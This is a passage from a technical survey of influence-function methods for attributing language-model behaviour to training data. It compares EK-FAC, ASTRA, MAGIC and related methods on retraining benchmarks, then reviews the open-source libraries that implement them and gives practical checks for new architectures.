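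MAGIC differentiates through training exactly but reaches only 0.833, plausibly because of the optimiser. At AdamW's first step, $m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt v$ its absolute value, so the update depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign. A derivative cannot predict that removing a sequence will flip this sign for some weights, and early steps matter a lot in a run of only 16.

### Curvature error and the limits of one checkpoint

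An EK-FAC score can be inaccurate because the curvature matrix is poor or because the influence formula itself only describes a small change to one finished model. ASTRA refines the EK-FAC answer with an iterative solver, which reduces the first kind of error but not the second.

On GPT-2, the leave-one-out results suggest that the formula causes more error than the curvature approximation. Liu and colleagues also ran a second implementation of EK-FAC, from Bergson, which scored 0.681. The three versions of EK-FAC differ by less than 0.04, while following the whole training run with MAGIC or AdamW-influence adds about 0.15. But all three ignore curvature between layers and use Kronecker factors, so they probably share much of their error. ASTRA avoids these assumptions and usually raised the LDS, so curvature error also lowers the score.

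Following the whole training run does not by itself make the scores accurate. Deng et al. and Liu et al. both tested GPT-2 on the same text with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and their results for AdamW-influence were almost identical (0.842 and 0.845). If the set-ups are as similar as this suggests, SGD-influence did worse with the whole run (0.480) than EK-FAC did with the last checkpoint. This may be because EK-FAC's inverse shrinks directions with large gradients, as AdamW does, and SGD-influence does not.

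None of these experiments tests both ASTRA and MAGIC on the same retrained language models, so we can't tell how much a perfect curvature matrix would narrow the gap between EK-FAC's LDS of 0.257 and MAGIC's 0.983.

### Removing a property from the pretraining data

All the language-model tests above start from a pretrained model. Sindlinger and colleagues instead trained GPT-2-type models from scratch, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the pretraining data and another on the same data without the sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the first model got a test item right, they used that item as a query and checked whether the scores ranked the removed sentences highly.

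Each grammar item was a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The team scored 5 million training sentences for each property. They ranked them by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which should cancel whatever the two sentences have in common. The next table gives the results at 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that came from the removed set.

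| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| "There are" with a quantifier ("few") | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Word order in "which" questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

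K-FAC was the best of the three in every row, so modelling the curvature helped. But a keyword search with BM25 did at least as well on two of the four properties. For reflexive sentences, its top ten all came from the removed set, and it matched K-FAC on "which" questions. It did worse on the other two.

Many of K-FAC's apparent mistakes were sensible. For a reflexive query, it might return a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee", which also trains the model to match a pronoun to its noun. Errors in the filters also affect the percentages. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which" questions found only 62% of the relevant sentences, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were relevant. A method could therefore rank a good example first without raising its percentage.

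The experiment also compared facts, such as which city is the capital of a country. For these, the team removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and those that mentioned only one if that entity was rare enough. The keyword search and all three influence methods struggled. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for the model trained on general text, and at most 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar was best, with K-FAC close behind. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the entities. Some were fragments such as a place name and a date, which the team blames on scaling all gradients to the same length.

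Retraining noise complicates the results for facts. Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training data, the Wikipedia model got 20.5% right. Filtering reduced this only to 17.3%, because the model lost 261 facts but gained 158 others. Some gains have a real cause. For example, removing "Warsaw" removes a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But if many of the gains are random, so are many of the losses, and the removed sentences were not responsible for those answers.

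Results from the smallest models raise a more basic doubt about what the percentages measure. With 68 million training tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. Only the unfiltered model got 276 of the pairs right, but only the filtered model got another 312 right, so the 276 are poor evidence of learning from the removed sentences. Yet the influence methods recovered reflexive sentences more precisely at small scales than at 5.6 billion tokens, so they can evidently find sentences of the right kind without finding what made the model answer correctly.

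For reflexives and negative polarity items, the ranking also depended on subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence. A user who wants to explain an ordinary output has no incorrect sentence to score. For the other two grammatical properties and for facts, scoring the correct sentence alone gave similar results.

The eigenvalue correction made almost no difference. On a smaller set of 500,000 sentences per property, EK-FAC averaged 56.1% over the four grammatical properties and K-FAC averaged 55.9%. Their scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. In this comparison, the team applied the inverse curvature before compressing the gradients. A less compute-intensive version of K-FAC, which combines the two operations and was used for the main results, averaged 54.1%.

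How the gradients were stored changed the ranking more than the correction did. The team also tried the query batching of Grosse and colleagues. The resulting rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the projected versions on 16 queries per property, but query batching found no more of the removed sentences than they did.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per setting, all with the same architecture. They removed whole categories of sentences, so they did not test whether deleting the ten highest-ranked sentences would change the model. Concurrent work by William Dai and colleagues, which they cite, comes closer to such a test. On 15 grammatical phenomena, deleting the most influential sentences that the filters had missed lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number at random.

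### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

If a training example's positive influence score is right, giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour, and deleting it should weaken the behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this for abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and took the 2.5% with the highest scores, which they call "helpful", and the 2.5% with the lowest, which they call "harmful". They then doubled the weight of a group or deleted it, and fine-tuned again from the same base model with the data in the same order.

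The results did not reliably follow the predictions. Both changes had unstable effects during training, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent trend. The formula describes an infinitesimal change to one example, but these were large changes to a group. The query was also the log-probability of sample refusals, which can shift without affecting how often the model abstains, the outcome that was measured. Still, anyone who uses influence scores to choose training data will make changes of about this size and care about the model's behaviour.

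Next, the team kept the selected questions and rewrote their answers. One question, from a "helpful" example, asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. The models abstained more after training on new answers that declined to respond, and less after training on new answers that responded. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those from rewriting random examples, so EK-FAC had found examples with some bearing on the behaviour.

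This success does not validate the influence formula, because the original score estimates the effect of giving more weight to the answer already in the data, while rewriting replaces that answer and its gradient. The predicted effect of a replacement is the new example's score minus the old one's. Luo and colleagues computed scores for the rewritten answers that decline, and these were higher than the old scores, which agrees with the change in behaviour. But those answers were examples of the behaviour in the query, so even a rough method should get the sign of the difference right.

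The team repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests with OLMo 2 7B. The table shows the results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A higher score means a safer model, and fine-tuning on the unmodified data gave 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | "Helpful" | "Harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
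| Rewrite answers to favour refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite answers to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight moved both influence-ranked groups in the wrong direction, though by little more than it moved the random group. Rewriting "helpful" answers to oppose refusal did far more damage than rewriting random ones. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random answers did almost as much damage, lowering the score from 0.792 to 0.346, compared with 0.334 for "helpful" ones.

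## Which software can be reused, and which layers does it support?

Six open-source libraries compute influence scores for PyTorch models, and two more compute only the curvature matrix. Most of them support a layer only if they recognise the code that implements it. Two mathematically identical models can therefore get different coverage if only one stores its weights in a standard linear layer.

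### How hooks record a layer

PyTorch builds a network out of modules, such as `nn.Linear`, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs during a particular module's forward or backward pass. K-FAC needs the activations $a_t$ and the output gradients $g_t$ of each layer, and hooks can supply both without changes to the model's code.

For example, in curvlinops, one of the two curvature libraries, one hook runs just before the layer's multiplication and adds $a_ta_t^\top$ to a running total for the input factor. A second hook, attached to the layer's output, adds $g_tg_t^\top$ to the total for the output factor when backpropagation reaches that output. Influence libraries can use the same $a_t$ and $g_t$ to compute training gradients, since a linear layer's gradient is $\sum_t g_ta_t^\top$.

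This works only if the library recognizes the operation the module applies to its input. In *Simple Influence*, the developer pomonam gives the example of a custom module that stores a weight matrix directly and multiplies by it in its own code. The calculation is the same as in `nn.Linear`, but the library collects no EK-FAC statistics for the module, so the influence score omits that layer.

Hooks can also record the wrong numbers. According to the curvlinops documentation, its hooks are designed for networks that call each module exactly once per forward pass. If a network calls a module twice, the results are wrong and no error appears. Another setting avoids this problem by tracing the whole calculation as a graph, but the tracing takes several seconds for a large model and must be repeated for every new batch size.

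Liu and colleagues designed dattri-LLM to treat each call as a separate layer. It also accounts for gradient checkpointing, which reruns parts of the forward pass to save memory and would otherwise trigger the same hooks twice.

### The Conv1D problem in GPT-2

Most researchers load GPT-2 from Hugging Face's Transformers library, which stores the attention and MLP matrices in a module called `Conv1D`. Despite its name, `Conv1D` is a linear layer with its weight matrix transposed. The smallest GPT-2 has 48 `Conv1D` modules, which hold 85 million of its 124 million weights, and its only `nn.Linear` module is the output layer.

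A library that looks for `nn.Linear` therefore finds only one layer, which most studies exclude because its output factor is so large. If the user excludes it too, the library has no layers left to analyze.

curvlinops and Kronfluence's *Influence Functions with (Eigenvalue-corrected) Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, the best-known implementation of EK-FAC, accept only linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions, so their users need to replace each Conv1D in GPT-2 with an `nn.Linear` that holds the transposed weights. The model's predictions stay the same, which is easy to check, and pomonam's GPT-2 example includes a function that makes the swap. dattri-LLM recognises Conv1D directly. Even after the swap, GPT-2's query, key and value weights share one matrix, so K-FAC still fits a single output factor to all three.

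The *Layer collection* in NNGeometry, the other curvature library, handles unsupported layers more safely by raising an error unless the user explicitly asks to ignore them.

### What each library is for

Kronfluence is the obvious choice for plain K-FAC or EK-FAC on a model of moderate size. It can batch queries and break scores down by layer and by token. Its developers report support for models such as Llama 3 8B and recommend LogIX for larger models or large numbers of queries.

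simple-influence is Kronfluence's minimal companion, which pomonam wrote to be easy to read and adapt. It covers some weights that Kronfluence leaves out, using a full curvature block for normalisation weights and a diagonal one for embeddings. These options work for EK-FAC influence functions but not for its version of SOURCE, which handles only linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions.

Bergson has the widest range of methods for language models. Quirke and colleagues released version 2.4.0 in October 2026, which includes EK-FAC, ASTRA, SOURCE, MAGIC and TrackStar. Its documentation page *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* gives commands for several other curvature matrices, including Shampoo, which, like K-FAC, uses two small factors per layer. Users can store compressed gradients on disk for later queries, or score a dataset in one pass without storing them. An add-on for Hugging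 Face's training code stores gradients as the model trains and slows training by about 17%.

The Bergson release page also compares methods on GPT-2 after four passes over WikiText, including ASTRA and MAGIC on the same retrained models. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.454. Refining it with ASTRA raised this to 0.685, and MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, scored 0.931. Better curvature closed about half of the gap between EK-FAC and MAGIC on this task.

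The advantage was much smaller for finding the most influential examples. Compared with random removal, removing the top 1% and retraining raised the query loss by 0.077 for ASTRA, 0.070 for EK-FAC and 0.062 for BM25 keyword search. The three confidence intervals overlap.

Choe and colleagues released the LogIX library with LoGra. The user selects modules by name or type, and the library writes their compressed gradients to disk. It can also wrap the standard training code of Hugging Face and PyTorch Lightning.

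TRAIS-Lab's *dattri* is better suited to comparing methods than to running them on large models. It includes EK-FAC, DataInf, LiSSA and TRAK, and leave-one-out and LDS tests. Its standard benchmarks range from a logistic regression with 7,840 weights to a music model with 13.3 million. The user writes the loss as a function of the parameters, and methods that only differentiate this function do not need to recognise particular modules. The full installation requires a PyTorch version older than 2.3, so it may need its own environment.

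dattri-LLM is a separate library by an overlapping team. It records gradients from an existing training loop when the user wraps the training call in a single `with` statement. Liu and colleagues tested this with Hugging Face's trainer, a reinforcement-learning library and the code that trains the OLMo models. The wrapped code can also act on the gradients. In one example, it dropped the least useful half of every batch while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B.

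The table compares the six. "Copies" means that each GPU holds the whole model, and "split" means that each holds only part of the weights, which is necessary when the model is too large for one GPU.

| Library | Main methods | Recognised layers | Several GPUs | Licence | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | K-FAC, EK-FAC | Linear, 2D convolution | Copies or split | Apache 2.0 | Version 1.0.0 |
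| simple-influence | EK-FAC, SOURCE | Linear, 2D convolution, embedding, two kinds of normalisation | No | Licence file in the repository | Last logged change in June 2024 |
| Bergson | EK-FAC, ASTRA, SOURCE, MAGIC, TrackStar | Linear | Copies or split, on several machines | MIT | Version 2.4.0, October 2026 |
| LogIX | LoGra, K-FAC, EK-FAC | User selects by name or type | Copies; splitting disputed | Apache 2.0 | Marked as under active development |
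| dattri | EK-FAC, DataInf, LiSSA, TRAK | Depends on the method | No | MIT | Last code change in November 2025 |
| dattri-LLM | K-FAC, EK-FAC, AdamW-influence, TracIn | Linear, Conv1D, convolution, embedding, normalisation | Copies or split | None given in the paper | Official release promised |

LogIX's developers list support for splitting a model across GPUs, but Liu and colleagues report that the current version cannot do it. The licence and date given here for dattri come from a third-party listing, Good First Issue's *TRAIS-Lab/dattri* page. The dattri-LLM paper gives a GitHub address for the code but also states that the official release will come once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

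dattri-LLM can record some layers for which it cannot build a K-FAC block. For example, it can record normalisation weights, but K-FAC cannot factor their curvature. For weights in modules it does not recognise, dattri-LLM can fall back on a hook attached to the weight itself. This hook captures only the gradient of the whole batch, not the separate activations and output gradients that K-FAC needs to compute its factors.

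### Libraries for curvature alone

curvlinops and NNGeometry compute curvature matrices and leave the influence scores to the user. They are useful for testing another library's factors, or as a starting point for a new method.

curvlinops offers both K-FAC-expand, which is the default, and K-FAC-reduce. It can sample labels from the model, use the dataset's labels, or calculate the output curvature exactly. The exact option needs one backward pass per output class, which is fine for a toy vocabulary and hopeless for a real one. It can also apply damping exactly or with Martens and Grosse's factored rule.

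curvlinops expects every example to have the same number of loss terms, so a language model's sequences should have equal lengths. According to its documentation, EK-FAC in version 3.0.0 also accepted only models with two-dimensional output, whereas a language model's output has three dimensions (sequence, position and vocabulary). The licence is MIT, according to Anaconda's *curvlinops-for-pytorch* page, and the last code change was in July 2026, according to Good First Issue's *f-dangel* page.

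Thomas George, the first author of the EK-FAC paper, wrote NNGeometry. Users can switch between diagonal, K-FAC and EK-FAC versions of the Fisher matrix by changing one argument (George, 2021). The software has an MIT licence, but its documentation still warns that core components may change between versions.

### Adapters and fused experts

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, normally builds the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter from ordinary `nn.Linear` modules, so an influence library that supports linear layers can record them. But the frozen matrix is also a linear module, so the user has to select the adapter modules by name. Otherwise the score will include weights that fine-tuning never changed.

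Quirke and colleagues automated this step in Bergson, which uses only the adapter's parameters when it loads an adapter. Bergson's documentation also describes an option that reshapes each gradient into a near-square matrix before projection. An 8 by 4,096 gradient becomes 128 by 256, so projecting it to 16 by 16 reduces both dimensions instead of expanding the shorter one from 8 to 16. In dattri-LLM, the user restricts the hooks to the adapter with a layer selector, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a rank-8 adapter this way.

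Despite its name, the `lora` setting in LogIX turns on LoGra's gradient projection, which uses small extra layers that resemble adapters.

Hooks on linear modules miss some adapters. PEFT stores adapters for embedding tables as bare parameters instead of linear modules. If a program adds the adapter to the frozen matrix before multiplying, it never calls the adapter's modules, so their hooks never run.

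Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem. Some implementations store all the experts' weights in one three-dimensional array and multiply by slices of it, which is faster than calling a separate module for each expert. None of the lists of supported layers above includes such an array. A hook-based library will therefore skip the experts, which usually hold most of the model's weights, for the same reason that it skips pomonam's custom module.

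Unpacking the array into a separate `nn.Linear` for each expert may not be enough, because many implementations merge all the sequences in a batch into one long list of tokens before sending them to the experts. The hook then records the right tokens but not which sequence each came from. The factors $A$ and $S$ are unaffected because they average over tokens, but EK-FAC's eigenvalues and the training gradients require a sum over each sequence. To compute these, the user has to keep track of the sequences separately and add up each one's contributions afterwards.

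### Speed and memory

Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with Kronfluence, Bergson and LogIX on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion weights. Each run used four H200 GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each and scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second as the fastest other library. The table shows sequences per second for EK-FAC, with a dash where a library ran out of memory.

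| Library | Curvature factors | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Projected | 337 | 116 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | Projected | 49.9 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 6.9 | – |
| Kronfluence | Full | 8.3 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Bergson | Full | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | – |

This comparison comes from the dattri-LLM project itself, and the libraries did not all run the same computation. dattri-LLM and LogIX projected each side of the gradient to 64 dimensions before fitting the curvature, so their factors had 64 rows. Kronfluence and Bergson fitted full factors, with thousands of rows.

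In a test of dattri-LLM alone on OLMo 3 7B, projecting the factors reduced running time and memory use but made the scores less accurate. Scoring 64 queries on a single B200 GPU took 126 seconds and 40 gigabytes of memory with projected factors, compared with 3,444 seconds and 139 gigabytes with full ones.

When every library used full factors, the gap was much smaller. On Pythia 410M, with one query and one A40 GPU, EK-FAC took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence. The difference grew with more queries. For 64 queries on GPT-2, dattri-LLM took 17 seconds and Bergson 171. That test used Bergson 0.26.1, which is well behind the current release.

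The comparison with LogIX is the fairest, since both libraries projected the gradients. dattri-LLM was 6.8 times as fast as LogIX at 0.5 billion weights and 2.3 times as fast at 32 billion. Part of its speed comes from how it handles gradients. For each layer and operation, it estimates whether it is quicker to use the activations and output gradients directly or to multiply them into a full gradient first. In tests with gradient dot products on Pythia 410M, always building the full gradient took 16 to 50% longer for sequences of up to 512 tokens, and never building it took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens.

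LogIX used less memory than dattri-LLM when both processed one sequence at a time. For EK-FAC on the 32-billion-parameter model, LogIX needed 70 gigabytes, compared with 122 for dattri-LLM. But LogIX could not split a model across GPUs in these tests, so it could not run the two largest models. dattri-LLM ran the 110-billion-parameter model across four GPUs, using an estimated 476 gigabytes.

Kronfluence ran out of memory in this benchmark on a model with 7 billion weights, although its developers report using it with Llama 3 8B. Memory use depends heavily on settings and layer widths, so a library that failed in the benchmark may still work for some models of that size.

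### Checking a new architecture

A mistake in K-FAC code rarely stops a program, because wrong factors still produce a plausible ranking. Dangel and colleagues admit that some of them had written K-FAC code that they could not fully test. If a library's developers have not tried an architecture, the following checks catch most errors before any compute-heavy run.

1. **List the covered weights.** Compare the names of the model's parameters with those of the modules that have hooks, and calculate the share of weights covered. For an unmodified GPT-2 with the output layer excluded, a library that recognises only `nn.Linear` would cover 0%. Check the filter settings too. Bergson's `filter_modules` pattern excludes the modules it matches, where one might expect it to select them, and the library leaves out biases by default.

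2. **Compare the recorded gradients with PyTorch's own.** Run one short sequence through the model and, for each linear layer, test whether

$$\sum_t g_ta_t^\top=\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}.$$

The two sides should agree up to rounding. A mismatch can result from a transposed matrix, a module that runs twice, or expert tokens in the wrong sequence. The next check is to add padding (empty tokens that make sequences equally long), which should not change the gradients. With some fast implementations of attention it does, and Bergson's `test_model_configuration` command tests for this.

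3. **Compare the factors with an exact matrix.** Build a tiny version of the architecture, with layers perhaps 16 units wide and a vocabulary of 50. Feed it a single example with a single token. The activations are then fixed, so K-FAC's block should equal the exact Gauss-Newton block for each linear layer, apart from noise in the sampled labels. Averaging over all 50 labels, weighted by their probabilities, removes the noise. This does not test the query and key matrices, whose gradients are zero when there is only one position to attend to.

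   Longer sequences need another test. Rotating a gradient does not change its length, so EK-FAC's eigenvalues for a layer must satisfy

$$\sum_i\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\big[\lVert\mathcal D\theta_\ell\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal D\theta_\ell$ is the pseudo-gradient summed over the sequence. If the two sides differ, the code may have squared each token's gradient before adding them up, or lost a constant factor from the loss. Use the same sampled labels on both sides. The labels also need a separate check, because the equation holds for the dataset's labels too. In simple-influence, for instance, the user's own loss function has to do the sampling.

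4. **Choose the damping.** One tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue is a common starting point, and Liu and colleagues used it for every EK-FAC implementation in their accuracy tests. pomonam notes an alternative that comes from the training schedule. SOURCE with a single segment reduces to an EK-FAC influence function with damping

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K},$$

where $\eta$ is the average learning rate and $K$ the number of training steps. A learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps give $\lambda=10$. This value applies to the loss that the optimiser actually used. If training averaged the loss over 512 tokens but the curvature comes from the summed loss, $\lambda$ has to be 512 times larger. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so with AdamW it is only a rough guide. Whichever rule one chooses, it is worth trying values ten times smaller and ten times larger to see how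 much the ranking changes.

5. **Test against retraining.** Fine-tune a small model of the same architecture on random subsets of the data and compute the LDS, using Bergson's `validate` command or dattri's metrics. Include gradient dot products and BM25 in the comparison, since EK-FAC should beat both to justify its computation. Set the damping with one group of queries and report the score on another. Quirke and colleagues warn that influence functions are especially sensitive to damping in tiny models, so the best value for the small model may not suit the large one.

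If EK-FAC scores poorly in the last test, ASTRA is worth trying on the same queries. If ASTRA barely raises the score, SOURCE or MAGIC is worth trying next.
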